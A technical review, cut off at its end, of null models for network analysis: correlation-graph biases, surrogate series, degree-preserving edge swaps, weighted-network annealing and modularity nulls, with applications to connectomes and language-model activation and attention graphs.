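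The team also replaced the uniform random graph with a null model that keeps every node's degree. This weakened the effect but did not remove it. Uneven degrees therefore explain part of the clustering in a correlation graph, but researchers using this null would still mistake the rest for a discovery.

Published small-world indices for correlation graphs of the brain range from about 1.5 to several tens, and the model easily covers that range. Such an index is therefore weak evidence about how the brain is wired. Hlinka and colleagues do not dispute findings of small-world structure in the brain's physical connections.

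### What short recordings add

Sampling error can create clustering even among unrelated units. With 20 independent samples from each of many such units, the correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and a cut-off of 0.38, ignoring signs, keeps 10% of the pairs. Two neighbours of the same unit will typically each have a correlation of about 0.45 with it. Their correlation with each other is then centred on 0.2 (or −0.2 if the signs differ), and it passes the cut-off about 18% of the time. With 500 samples and a cut-off that still keeps 10% of the pairs, the chance correlations are much smaller, and two neighbours of the same unit are connected just over 10% of the time.

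Bialonski, Wendler and Lehnertz (2011), in *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks*, found this pattern in simulations of independent random series. At densities around 10%, clustering could be more than twice that of a uniform random graph, while paths were at most about 1.2 times as long, so these graphs met the usual criterion for small worlds.

Slow variation makes things worse, because neighbouring samples then repeat much of the same information. Bialonski and colleagues smoothed their series by averaging every M consecutive points, and derived the number of independent points that would give the same spread of chance correlations:

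T_eff = T / (2M/3 + 1/(3M)).

With T = 500 and M = 30, this is only 25. Smoothing also made the degrees uneven, because series that by chance contained more slow variation had more edges. Some apparent hubs in such a graph can therefore result from sampling noise.

Zanin, Belkoura and colleagues (2018), in *Topological structures are consistently overestimated in functional complex networks*, tried to measure how much uncertainty in the correlations affects graph measures. Using 900 one-second recordings from 64 scalp electrodes, they drew many plausible values for each correlation, built a graph from each set of draws, and averaged the results. Compared with these averages, the usual single graph, built from one value per correlation, overestimated clustering and modularity by 19% and the small-world index by 13%.

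They also offer a correction that needs less computation. For each pair, they draw a new value from a bell curve centered on the measured correlation, with a width that depends on the effective number of samples. They then threshold the values to match the original graph's density. Using a hundred such graphs removed about 80% of the difference between the two methods.

It is less clear that the averaged graphs are closer to the truth. Zanin and colleagues point out that independent errors in the edges act like random rewiring. Rewiring breaks up triangles, so averaging over noisy draws will tend to lower clustering whether or not the original value was too high. In their one simulation with a known wiring, a star of ten nodes, the usual method recovered the star from substantially shorter recordings than the averaging method needed. The correction is a useful check on how fragile a result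 is, but the 19% is not an error rate measured against a known answer.

### Why rewiring is the wrong comparison

Rewiring moves edges as if they were independent of each other. If a researcher rewires the correlations themselves, the result may be a matrix that no data could produce. For example, if A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be at least 0.62, but rewiring could set it to 0.

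When correlations are strong or samples are few, a thresholded correlation graph is very unlikely to have as few triangles as a typical rewired graph. Any unweighted graph could in principle come from a correlation matrix, but every joined pair might have to be just above the cut-off and every other pair just below it. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) rejects degree-preserving nulls for correlation graphs because graphs made from independent random data have high clustering and rewired graphs have low clustering, so the comparison would show excess clustering even in random data.

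In *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity*, Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2012) take the slightly milder view that correlation is a legitimate way to measure connectivity and that rewiring is an inappropriate null for some measures but not all. Their estimates of small-world organization became more conservative when they used nulls that satisfy the constraints among correlations.

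Modularity has the same weakness, because its usual formula contains a degree-based null. If you apply that formula to a whole correlation matrix, with strengths in place of degrees, the expected correlation between neurons i and j is the product of their correlations with the summed activity of all neurons. This amounts to assuming that neurons are related only through that sum. According to the review by Masuda and colleagues, this null did worse at finding known communities of unequal size than a simpler one that expects the same value for every pair.

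### Hubs that reflect the size of a group

Correlation also changes what a high degree means. Suppose 100 neurons form one group of 30 and seven groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 between neurons in the same group and 0.1 between neurons in different groups. If pairs with a correlation above 0.3 get an edge, each neuron in the large group has 29 edges and each of the others has nine. The 30 neurons with the highest degree are the members of the largest group, and none of them has a special position in it. In a social network, a person must make each acquaintance separately, so a high degree usually reflects something about that person.

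Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, looked for hubs in two other ways. They searched for nodes that participate in several subnetworks, and for places in the brain where several systems are represented within a small volume. The two methods identified much the same regions, which differed from the hubs in earlier reports.

A standard measure of participation is

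P_i = 1 − Σ_s (k_is / k_i)²,

where k_i is the degree of node i and k_is is the number of its edges that go to group s. A neuron with 29 edges inside its own group has P = 0. One with five edges to each of four groups has P = 0.75, although its degree is only 20. The measure depends on how the researcher divided the nodes into groups, so an unsuitable null for modularity can distort it too. It is also unreliable for nodes with very few edges, where a single stray edge changes the score a great deal.

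The spatial method is hard to apply to language models because neurons in an ordinary layer have no physical location, and reordering them along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. Participation can still be used, and it would be a useful second test for any neuron called a hub because it has many correlations.

### Surrogate series

One way to avoid rewiring is to randomize the activity and then build the graph again. The randomized recordings are called surrogate series. Phase randomization, a common version, works as follows:

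1. Use a Fourier transform to split each unit's series into waves of different frequencies.
2. Keep the size of each wave, but shift it by a random amount, with separate random shifts for each unit.
3. Add the waves together again.
4. Compute the correlations, apply the original threshold rule, and measure the new graph.

Each unit needs its own shifts, because giving every unit the same shifts would preserve all the correlations and make the null graph identical to the real one. Other versions of this null model preserve different features of the activity.

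| Surrogate | What each unit keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled samples | Its exact values | Their order, and so any slow variation |
| Random phases | Its mix of slow and fast variation | Its exact values, including rare extremes |
| Random phases with values restored | Its exact values and, approximately, its mix of slow and fast variation | Other patterns in time |
| Rotation: join the end of the series to the start and turn it by a random amount | Its exact values and their order, except at the join | Its alignment with real time |

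Bialonski and colleagues used the third kind on recordings of 100 epileptic seizures in 60 patients. They divided each recording into 2.5-second windows (500 points) and made 20 surrogates of each series. In the seizure they present in detail, clustering and path length differed clearly from the surrogate values during the seizure, but much less before and after it. With one of their two correlation measures, the surrogates nearly matched the real graphs outside the seizure. A comparison with uniform random graphs would have suggested non-random structure throughout.

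Hlinka and colleagues object that surrogates test the wrong hypothesis for claims about structure. Surrogate units are independent, so a real graph can differ from the surrogates merely because its units are related in some way. With enough data, the graph of the 100 randomly wired nodes would also differ from its surrogates, despite the nodes having no organization. Surrogates can therefore show that clustering is more than an artifact of short or slow recordings, but not that it exceeds what transitivity produces among related units.

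### Random correlation matrices

To test for structure beyond transitivity, the null needs correlations of realistic strength. Zalesky and colleagues generated such nulls with an algorithm by Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer, known as H–Q–S. It creates random covariance matrices whose entries have, on average, the same mean and variance as the real ones. For a correlation matrix with off-diagonal mean μ and variance σ²:

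1. Compute ℓ = (1 − μ²)/σ², rounded down, with a minimum of 2.
2. For each node, draw ℓ random numbers from a normal distribution with mean √(μ/ℓ) and variance √(μ²/ℓ² + σ²/ℓ) − μ/ℓ.
3. For each pair of nodes, multiply their numbers position by position and add up the products. This gives the covariance.
4. Divide each covariance by the two nodes' standard deviations, which are the square roots of the diagonal entries, to obtain correlations. Then threshold as before.

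If the real correlations average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then ℓ = 24, and the numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0.065 and variance 0.037. Because every entry is computed from lists of numbers, the matrix satisfies the limits that two correlations place on a third. At a density of 10%, its graph would have a clustering coefficient of roughly a third, compared with 0.10 for a uniform random graph. The mean and spread of the correlations are enough to explain any clustering up to about that level.

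The H–Q–S null draws every node's values from the same distribution, so it doesn't model differences between nodes. Real correlation graphs usually have uneven degrees, and a difference from this null might reflect only that unevenness. The recipe also fails when the average correlation is negative, because step 2 then requires the square root of a negative number.

The review by Masuda and colleagues describes a stricter alternative, a configuration model for correlation matrices. On average, it preserves each node's variance and the sum of its covariances with all other nodes, and it is otherwise as random as possible. This is the closest equivalent of keeping degrees fixed that still yields a valid matrix. But the model preserves these sums before thresholding, so the degrees in the final graph can still differ from the real ones.

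Hlinka and colleagues asked how much clustering a randomly wired system would produce, and neither kind of matrix is enough to answer this. The amount depends on the density and strength of the underlying connections, which researchers who use correlations typically do not know. Hlinka and colleagues called a suitable test an open problem.

### Partial correlation

Another approach is to change the edges instead of the null. The partial correlation between X and Z, given Y, is what remains of their correlation after removing the part that Y accounts for:

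(ρ_XZ − ρ_XY ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XY²)(1 − ρ_YZ²)).

If the correlations X–Y and Y–Z are both 0.8 and X–Z is 0.64, the partial correlation between X and Z controlling for Y is zero, so the X–Z edge disappears, which breaks the triangle. A full partial-correlation graph uses the inverse of the covariance matrix to adjust each pair for all the other nodes. Some brain studies have found that such graphs resemble the brain's physical connections more closely than ordinary correlation graphs do.

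Partial-correlation graphs still need their own null model. Zalesky and colleagues found that these graphs are inherently less clustered than random graphs, so the uniform null is biased in the opposite direction, and a real excess of triangles could go unnoticed.

Partial correlations also require far more data than ordinary correlations. For N nodes and T independent samples from a normal distribution, the standard error after Fisher's z-transformation is about 1/√(T − N − 1) for a partial correlation and 1/√(T − 3) for an ordinary one. For a layer of 768 neurons recorded over 1,000 independent tokens, these are 0.066 and 0.032. With fewer samples than neurons, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so estimating partial correlations requires an added assumption, such as that most of them are zero.

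Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks*, avoid the inversion by adjusting for one node at a time. Their clustering coefficient for node i averages the size of the partial correlation between j and l, given i, over all pairs of other nodes, with more weight on pairs in which both nodes are strongly correlated with i. The measure needs no threshold and uses negative correlations. In brain scans of people of various ages, it declined with age more clearly than conventional clustering coefficients did, although they caution that this decline is not an established fact against which to test the measure. They also found that a region's conventional clustering coefficient mostly followed its overall connectivity, a problem the new measure avoids. However, because the new measure adjusts for only one node at a time, a triangle caused by a fourth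 node can remain.

### From time steps to tokens

Most of this research uses recordings over time, while an activation-correlation graph of a language model uses tokens as samples. Hlinka and colleagues conjecture that the bias extends to data other than time series because it arises from the correlations themselves. The limits that two correlations place on a third certainly hold for neurons measured across tokens. Text also causes correlations between neurons in several ways that have little to do with any organization among them.

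Token position can make otherwise unrelated neurons look clustered. Suppose the activity of 100 neurons drifts upward through a text, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with token position but is otherwise independent. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.49. At a threshold of 0.4, every pair is connected, so the neurons form a cluster and all 100 may look like hubs. Partial correlation removes most of this correlation if the graph includes many of the affected neurons, because position can be estimated from their combined activity. Adjusting for the other 98 neurons reduces a pair's correlation from 0.49 to 0.01, but adjusting for only one reduces it to 0.33. A more direct remedy is to subtract each neuron's average activity at each position before computing correlations.

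Chance correlations between neurons tend to be larger in shorter texts. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a neuron's activity may change slowly along a text. If it behaved like a moving average over ten tokens, a 100-token passage would be equivalent to about 15 independent samples, and chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Graphs from short prompts would then look more clustered than graphs from long ones for this reason alone. Graphs should therefore be compared using the same number of tokens, preferably after checking that activity varies at a similar rate in each. If texts of different lengths are pooled, two neurons that are both more active in long documents will be correlated across the pool even if they are unrelated within each document.

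A few very large activations can have an even stronger effect. For example, two independent neurons with variance 1 might both reach 50 at a single token out of 1,000. That token raises both variances to about 3.5 and the covariance to 2.5, so the correlation becomes 0.71. Any group of neurons that spike on the same token will form a cluster in which every pair is connected. Correlating the ranks of the activations instead of their values would reduce the effect to about 0.003. Leaving out the token would also remove the effect, and any clusters that disappear depended on that token.

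The standard surrogates do not catch these problems. Rotating or phase-randomizing each neuron's activity destroys its alignment with token position and moves large values to different tokens. The correlations due to position and spikes therefore disappear from the null but remain in the real graph, where they count as structure. A better surrogate for language models swaps whole texts:

1. Cut all texts to the same length.
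2. For each neuron separately, put the texts in a random order, but leave the order of tokens within each text unchanged.
3. Compute the correlations across all tokens and build the graph as before.

Neuron X's activity at the tenth token of one text is now paired with neuron Y's activity at the tenth token of another. Each neuron keeps its drift with position, its slow variation within a text, and any large value that always occurs at the first token. The new pairing removes only the correlation that arose because the neurons were processing the same content. Large values tied to particular words will also no longer line up across neurons, so they need a separate check.

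Like other surrogates, this one can show that neurons respond to shared content, but not that their correlations are unusually clustered. To test for clustering, a researcher could subtract the position averages, deal with the extreme tokens, and compare the remaining correlation matrix with random matrices with the same mean and variance.

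## Randomizing connections while keeping every node's degree

Graphs of learned weights are usually compared with a degree-preserving null, in which every node keeps its number of edges but is connected to random partners. The standard version is the configuration model, in which every graph with the given degrees is equally likely. Correlation graphs need nulls that respect the limits correlations place on one another, because two strong correlations can force a third, which does not happen with learned weights.

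Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016), in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences*, trace the idea to 1938, when Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings studied 26 girls at a training school in New York State. Each girl named three preferred dining partners, and the researchers compared the resulting network with seven versions randomized by hand. In those versions each girl still made three choices, but the number she received varied at random. A very popular girl could therefore stand out against this null, but not against one that also preserved the number of choices each girl received.

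### What unequal degrees produce on their own

Suppose a graph has m edges, and therefore 2m edge ends. If we pair the ends at random, each of node i's k_i ends connects to one of node j's k_j ends with probability about k_j/2m. The expected number of edges between the two nodes is then about k_i k_j/2m.

Clustering depends on whether two neighbours of a node share an edge. Neighbours tend to have high degrees, because a node with 20 edges is 20 times as likely to be at the end of a random edge as a node with one. Apart from the edge that leads to it, a neighbour has on average (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ further edges, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. To estimate the chance that two neighbours are joined, multiply this number by itself and divide by 2m, which equals n⟨k⟩:

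C ≈ (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)² / (n⟨k⟩³).

The table compares two graphs with 1,000 nodes and an average degree of 10. The degree variance of 102 comes from the thresholded bell curve described earlier.

| | Uniform random graph | Random graph with degree variance 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared degree | 110 | 202 |
| Further edges of a typical neighbour | 10 | 19.2 |
| Two-step routes from an average node | 100 | 192 |
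| Expected clustering | 0.010 | 0.037 |

A graph with these degrees and a clustering coefficient of 0.037 would have 3.7 times the clustering that the uniform null predicts, but about what the degree-preserving null predicts. In the thresholded bell curve, two neighbours of a node were joined with probability 0.032, so its degrees are enough to explain its clustering. The estimate of 0.037 is slightly high because it allows two hubs to share more than one edge.

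Hubs also shorten paths, because they give an average node almost twice as many two-step routes to other nodes. And they often connect to one another. Two nodes with 37 edges each have an expected 37 × 37/10,000 = 0.14 edges between them, compared with 0.01 for two nodes with ten edges each. The best-connected nodes therefore form a dense group even when partners are chosen at random. Researchers call such a group a rich club only if it is denser than expected under the null model.

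Unequal degrees can also produce apparent motifs, which are small patterns of edges that occur more often than expected. In a feed-forward loop, node A sends edges to B and C, and B also sends one to C. For a large, sparse directed graph, the same reasoning about edge ends gives an expected number of

⟨out(out − 1)⟩ · ⟨in · out⟩ · ⟨in(in − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩³,

where "out" and "in" are the numbers of edges a node sends and receives. The three averages correspond to A, B and C. If every edge has a random source and a random target, and nodes send two edges on average, the formula gives 8 loops. Now suppose a tenth of the nodes send 20 edges each and the rest send none, while the targets remain random. The average is still two, but the expected number of loops rises to 76.

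### Swapping edges

The usual way to generate graphs with fixed degrees is the double-edge swap. For an undirected graph:

1. Pick two edges at random, x–y and w–z.
2. Choose at random between replacing them with x–z and w–y, or with x–w and y–z.
3. If the replacement would join a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge, keep the current graph, but count the attempt as a step.
4. Repeat many times.

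In the six-node example, suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the other, and edge 3–4 is the bridge. If the program replaces edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6, each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so the degrees stay the same, but both triangles disappear and clustering falls from 0.78 to 0. If the program had picked 1–2 and 3–4 instead, both replacements would have duplicated an existing edge (1–3 or 2–3), so it would have left the graph unchanged.

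This example is small enough to list every graph in the null model. There are 54 graphs in which nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the others have degree 2.

| Graph | How many of the 54 | Clustering | Highest modularity of any division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles and a bridge | 6 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| One triangle | 24 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| No triangles | 24 | 0 | 0.12 |

Average clustering across graphs with the same degrees is 0.21, below the 0.33 for connected uniform random graphs with six nodes and seven edges. Keeping the degrees lowers the expected clustering here because the degrees are unusually even, though it can raise it in other graphs. One in nine of the graphs with these degrees has two triangles, so the original's clustering is not especially rare. With only six nodes, even a graph with two clear groups can't be very unusual among graphs with the same degrees.

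Failed attempts must be counted in step 3, but Fosdick and colleagues note that incorrect programs tend to skip this. Each of the 54 graphs has 42 possible replacements, of which 14 succeed in graphs with two triangles and 11 or 12 succeed in the others. A program that counts only successful swaps therefore visits the two-triangle graphs 13.5% of the time instead of the correct 11.1%.

In a directed graph, the swap replaces A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B, so every node keeps its in-degree and out-degree. Swaps alone may miss some graphs. For example, if three nodes form the cycle A→B→C→A, the reversed cycle has the same degrees, but swapping any two edges of the original cycle would create a self-loop. The program must therefore sometimes reverse a whole three-node cycle as well.

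Some directed graphs need extra rules about which swaps are allowed. Fosdick and colleagues give the example of citation networks, where random swaps could have old papers citing newer ones. For an attention graph, the program has to reject swaps that would make a token attend to a later one. Tokens can attend to themselves, so a researcher who keeps those self-loops in the real graph should also allow them in the null.

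### Pairing edge ends

A faster method is to cut every edge in half and join the loose ends in random pairs. This preserves every degree, but it can join a node to itself or join the same two nodes twice. With the degrees of the 1,000-node example, this produces on average about 10 self-loops and 92 duplicate edges. Discarding the whole graph and starting over whenever this happens would sample correctly but almost never finish.

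Many programs just delete the unwanted edges. In the example, this removes only about 2% of all edges, but a node with 73 edges loses about five, while a node with seven usually loses none. The null's hubs then have fewer edges than the data's, which can make the real graph look too clustered or its hubs too closely linked. Dutta, Fosdick and Clauset (2021) warn in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* that, for this reason, the deletions change the network in highly non-random ways.

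A different repair is to draw another pair of ends whenever a duplicate appears. This keeps the degrees but makes some graphs more likely than others. Milo, Kashtan and colleagues, in *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, tested this repair on a small network with one node that sends ten edges, one that receives ten, and ten that each send one and receive one. There are 91 graphs with these degrees, and only one of them has no edge between the two hubs. Over 100,000 draws, the repaired pairing method produced that graph too rarely, while swapping produced all 91 equally often, within sampling error.

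### How many swaps are enough

A single swap changes two edges, so the first graphs in a sequence of swaps are nearly identical to the original graph. The sequence has mixed once its graphs no longer depend on the starting graph. Ray, Pinar and Seshadhri (2012) calculated in *A stopping criterion for Markov chains when generating independent random graphs* that each attempted swap selects a given edge with probability of about 2/m, where m is the number of edges. After N attempts, the share of edges never selected is about e^(−2N/m). A triangle has three edges, so the share of triangles with no edge selected is about e^(−6N/m).

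| Attempts per edge | Edges never selected | Triangles never touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 78% | 47% |
| 1/2 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.005% | almost none |

If a researcher stops swapping edges too early, the null still contains some of the structure under test, and the real graph looks more ordinary than it is. The size of this effect depends on the measure, so a null can be random enough for clustering but still too similar to the data for modularity. Suppose a certain division of the real graph has a modularity of 0.40. After half a swap attempt per edge, 37% of the edges are still in place, so that division would have a modularity of about 0.15 in the null. Almost all of the original triangles would be gone by then.

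Dutta and colleagues observed this drift in a network with 2,742 edges. They measured its assortativity, the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree, after m/8, m/4 and m/2 swaps, and the values moved steadily away from the original network's. Once their test detected convergence, the distribution was almost the same as after 1,000 swaps per edge.

Recommendations for the number of swaps vary. Ray and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs from each of several real networks and compared clustering, diameter and one other measure. Half a swap attempt per edge gave clearly wrong distributions, while five attempts gave nearly the same distributions as seven and a half. Milo and colleagues found that the number of feed-forward loops in a bacterial gene network settled after about one attempt per edge, but they describe 100 as more than adequate for many networks. Across 509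 networks, Dutta and colleagues typically detected convergence after about 20 swaps per edge. They prefer to stop too late rather than too early, since extra swaps only add computing time. Twenty per edge is a sensible minimum for a sparse graph, and 100 usually takes little computing time.

Dense graphs need more swap attempts because a larger share of attempts fail. Dutta and colleagues estimate that at density ρ, about 2ρ − ρ² of attempts would create a duplicate edge, which is 2% at a density of 0.01, 28% at 0.15 and 75% at 0.5. In sparse graphs that have already mixed, they found that another two attempts per edge were generally enough to produce an effectively independent graph. At densities of 0.134 or more, they recommend estimating the number of attempts needed between samples for each graph. The software page *Network models* lists a function for dense graphs that searches directly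 for pairs of edges it can swap. If more than half the possible edges are present, fewer attempts fail when the missing edges are swapped instead. This still preserves each node's degree because the number of missing edges at each node stays the same.

A program can measure the share of edges that have never moved by marking each edge when a successful swap replaces it. Comparing the final edge list with the original is less reliable, because swaps can recreate some original edges by chance. In the 1,000-node example with strong hubs, even a fully mixed graph would share about 4% of its edges with the original. Moving every edge does not guarantee mixing, so researchers should also double the number of swaps and check that the null distribution of the measure they plan to report does not change.

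### The dispute over network motifs

In the early 2000s, Milo and colleagues reported that feed-forward loops and some other patterns were more common in gene networks and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* than in random graphs that kept every node's degree. Oliver King pointed out that their method of pairing edge ends did not sample those graphs uniformly, and the team then repeated the comparison with different methods. These comparisons measure how far each pattern's count is from the null average in standard deviations.

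| Network and null | Average number of loops in the null | Distance of the real network |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes, swapping | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| *E. coli* genes, pairing | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Worm neurons, swapping | 88 | 3.6 |
| Worm neurons, pairing | 95 | 3.0 |

King was right about the bias, but correcting it did not overturn the result. If anything, the excess in the worm became slightly clearer.

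According to Fosdick and colleagues, critics also argued that the comparison overlooked the spatial structure of nervous systems. If nearby neurons are more likely to connect, three neurons close together will often form a closed pattern whether or not the pattern has a function. Swapping edges without regard to distance breaks up these local groups, so the null has too few such patterns. The 3.6 standard deviations show that degrees alone do not explain the worm's loops, but not that the loops have a function. Showing a function requires a null that also keeps the effect of distance. The dispute led researchers to develop spatial nulls for brain networks.

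### Keeping strength as well as degree

If the edges have weights, the simplest null model leaves every edge in place and shuffles the weights among them. This keeps every node's degree and the full set of weights but changes node strengths (the sum of the weights on each node's edges). It tests whether the positions of the strong connections matter, given the wiring. Filan and colleagues used this kind of shuffle within each layer.

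In the weighted six-node graph, the hub has five weak edges and a strength of 1.5. The average edge weight is 0.47, so the null model gives the hub an expected strength of 2.36 after a shuffle, much higher than its actual strength.

Swapping edges has the same problem when each weight moves with its edge. In directed graphs, the standard functions in *Network models* preserve the total weight of each node's outgoing edges but not of its incoming edges. Preserving all degrees and strengths while randomizing everything else is harder, and Fosdick and colleagues called the general case an open problem.

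Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024), in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, offer a good approximation. Simulated annealing is a search method that accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it does not get stuck. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Randomize the edges with about ten swaps per edge.
2. Calculate the error E, the average squared difference between each node's strength in the original and in the randomized graph.
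3. Pick two edges at random and propose exchanging their weights.
4. Accept the exchange if it lowers E. If it would raise the error to E′, accept it with probability e^(−(E′ − E)/T), where T is called the temperature.
5. Start with T = 1,000, make 10,000 proposals, halve T, and continue for 100 such stages.

The team compared this method with two others on four brain networks, generating 10,000 random graphs per method for each network. One alternative was ordinary swapping, called Maslov–Sneppen rewiring in this field. The other, by Rubinov and Sporns, also swaps edges first, then gives the largest remaining weights to the edges whose nodes are furthest below their original strengths. Annealing preserved the strengths best in all four networks, with average rank correlations between original and randomized strengths of at least 0.996.

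The differences were large for hubs. In one network of 1,000 brain regions, 2% of the nodes were hubs by strength, and the strength distribution had a long upper tail.

| Method | Random graphs with a long upper tail | Average share of nodes that are hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Maslov–Sneppen | 0.03% | not stated |
| Rubinov–Sporns | 100% | 1.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 100% | 1.96% |

Annealing also did best overall on 37 weighted networks from other fields, most of them social, but it was less accurate for very sparse networks and for those with extremely uneven degrees or weights. Milisav and colleagues acknowledge that the rewiring program they used for its first step does not sample uniformly when degrees differ greatly, though another program could replace it.

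Whether the team found a weighted rich club, a group of high-degree nodes with unusually strong connections to one another, depended on the null. They found none in any of the four networks with the Rubinov–Sporns null, and in the two networks from the Lausanne dataset they found one only with annealing. Here the null that preserved more made the finding easier to obtain, which is the reverse of the usual effect. The team attributes this to high-degree brain regions having many weak, long-range connections, which make them weaker than their degrees suggest. The other nulls gave these regions too much strength, as the shuffle does to the hub in the six-node graph, so the real connections between them looked unremarkable.

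A version for graphs with positive and negative weights preserves each node's positive and negative strengths separately, which would suit weight graphs that keep their signs. Another version, for directed graphs, exchanges weights only among edges that leave the same node, so each node's total outgoing weight stays exactly the same. This could be useful for attention graphs, where the weights a token gives to itself and earlier tokens add up to 1.

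Because annealing is approximate, a study should report how much error remains. *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* reports 500 annealed nulls for each person and a remaining difference in strength of 0.0011 to 0.0014 per node. Readers also need the typical strength of a node to judge whether this difference is small.

### The null inside modularity

The k_i k_j/2m that random pairing predicts is also the term that modularity subtracts. For a given division into groups,

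Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j/2m),

where A_ij is 1 if nodes i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs in the same group. If someone chose the groups without looking at the edges, Q would average about zero in a large random graph.

Researchers normally use the edges to choose a division, searching for the one with the highest Q. Any random graph has chance patterns that some division will fit, so the maximum Q is usually well above zero. Among the 54 six-node graphs, the lowest maximum is 0.12 and the average maximum is 0.18. The maximum can be far higher in sparse graphs. A ring of 1,000 nodes has no natural groups, but cutting it into 40 arcs of 25 nodes leaves 96% of its edges inside groups, compared with an expected 2.5% under the formula, so Q = 0.935.

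A maximized modularity therefore needs its own set of null graphs, even though the formula already accounts for degrees. The researcher generates graphs with the same degrees, searches each one for its best division, and compares the resulting modularities with the real graph's. For the graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, the maximized modularity Q is 0.36, twice the null average, but six of the 54 null graphs also reach that value.

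For weighted graphs, it also matters whether the null preserves node strength. In 97% of the 37 networks that Milisav and colleagues examined, nulls that preserved strength had lower modularity than nulls that preserved only degree. A weighted network will therefore usually look more modular against the stricter null. The search must also be equally thorough for the real and null graphs. If a program tries 100 random starting points on the real graph and only one on each null graph, the real graph will tend to score higher even if it has no more structure.

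## Deciding how much the null should preserve

If uneven degrees are not enough to explain a result, another ordinary property may explain it, such as a tendency of nearby nodes to connect. Researchers can test these explanations one at a time by adding each one to the properties that the null preserves.

| Property added to the null | How to generate the graphs | What a remaining difference requires |
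|---|---|---|
| Numbers of nodes and edges | Place the edges at random | Something beyond density |
| Degree of each node | Swap edges | Something beyond uneven degrees |
| Strength of each node | Swap edges, then rearrange the weights by simulated annealing | Something beyond some nodes having heavier connections |
| Lengths of the edges | Swap only edges of similar length | Something beyond nearby nodes connecting |
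| Number of edges between each pair of classes | Swap only edges that join the same two classes | Something beyond which kinds of node connect |

Each addition leaves fewer possible graphs and narrows the question. The order of the last three rows can vary, because a null can keep classes without keeping strengths or lengths. *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026), for example, compares real networks with uniform random graphs, graphs that keep the degrees, and graphs that keep both the degrees and the number of edges between groups.

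### Distance and classes

The dispute over the worm's feed-forward loops showed the need for nulls that preserve the effect of distance. One way to build such a null is to sort the edges into bins by length and swap endpoints only within each bin. *Signal propagation via cortical hierarchies* uses this method, which preserves every node's degree exactly and the edge lengths approximately. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories to transitions* uses a null that also approximately preserves the relation between an edge's weight and its length.

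In *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2025), Salova and Kovács tested which of these constraints matter, using maps of individual neurons from a fly, a mouse and a human. They generated random graphs that kept either the effect of distance, the degrees, or the degrees together with the total length of all edges. The best-connected neuron in the mouse tissue has 881 partners, about ten times as many as the distance-only null predicts. With only the degrees fixed, connected neurons were on average 2.6 times as far apart as in the real tissue. The null that kept both degrees and total length generally came closest to the real clustering and number of triangles. For average path length, the simpler nulls often did nearly as well, so the importance of distance depends on the measure.

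Distance alone may explain more at a coarser scale. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, found that an exponential decline in connections with distance accounts for many properties of the network between regions of the fly brain.

Neurons in a layer of a language model have no location, but each edge in an attention graph has a length, which is the number of tokens between its two ends. If tokens mostly attend to recent tokens, that alone can produce local clusters. A null for an attention graph should therefore swap only edges of similar length.

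A null model can preserve the number of edges between each pair of node classes. To do this, a program replaces A→B and C→D with A→D and C→B only if A and C belong to the same class and B and D do too. In a language model, the classes could be layers or component types.

In *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis of the male Drosophila*, Kopel (2026) shows how much classes can explain in a male fly's nervous system. Kopel modelled a walker on a network of 166,700 neurons. At each step, the walker moves to a partner neuron with probability proportional to the number of synapses between them. The second eigenvalue of this process is the factor by which the most persistent trace of the starting point shrinks per step.

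| Graph | Second eigenvalue | Steps for the trace to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 0.945 | 12 |
| Null that keeps degrees | about 0.15 | less than 1 |
| Null that also keeps edge counts between broad classes | 0.928 | 9 |
| Null that also keeps edge counts between cell types | 0.9446–0.9447 | 12 |

The fly's slow mixing is almost exactly what one would expect under the null that keeps cell types, though it looks like a discovery about the fly's fine wiring when compared with the degree-preserving null.

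### A fly network that seemed to learn faster

Nulls also matter when researchers use a wiring diagram as the architecture of an artificial network. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) studies a model of the fly's visual system with 45,669 nodes and 1,513,231 directed edges. A linear decoder predicts the direction of a moving visual edge from the network's activity. Dhiman trained the network for five or ten steps, with three random seeds, and compared it with networks that had the same numbers of nodes, edges and parameters but different wiring.

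The original comparison was between the fly network and a random graph that was uniform except that it kept the fly network's self-connections. After five steps, the fly network had a loss of 0.514 and a mean activity of 0.656, compared with 0.698 and 1.861 for the random graph. This suggested that evolution had found a wiring that learns faster and uses less activity. However, both networks had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring, which put the random graph at a disadvantage.

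Dhiman then started both networks from the same random initialization, and later replaced the uniform random graph with a degree-preserving one. The differences below are the random network's value minus the fly network's, so positive values favour the fly network.

| Starting weights | Random graph | Steps | Loss difference | Activity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
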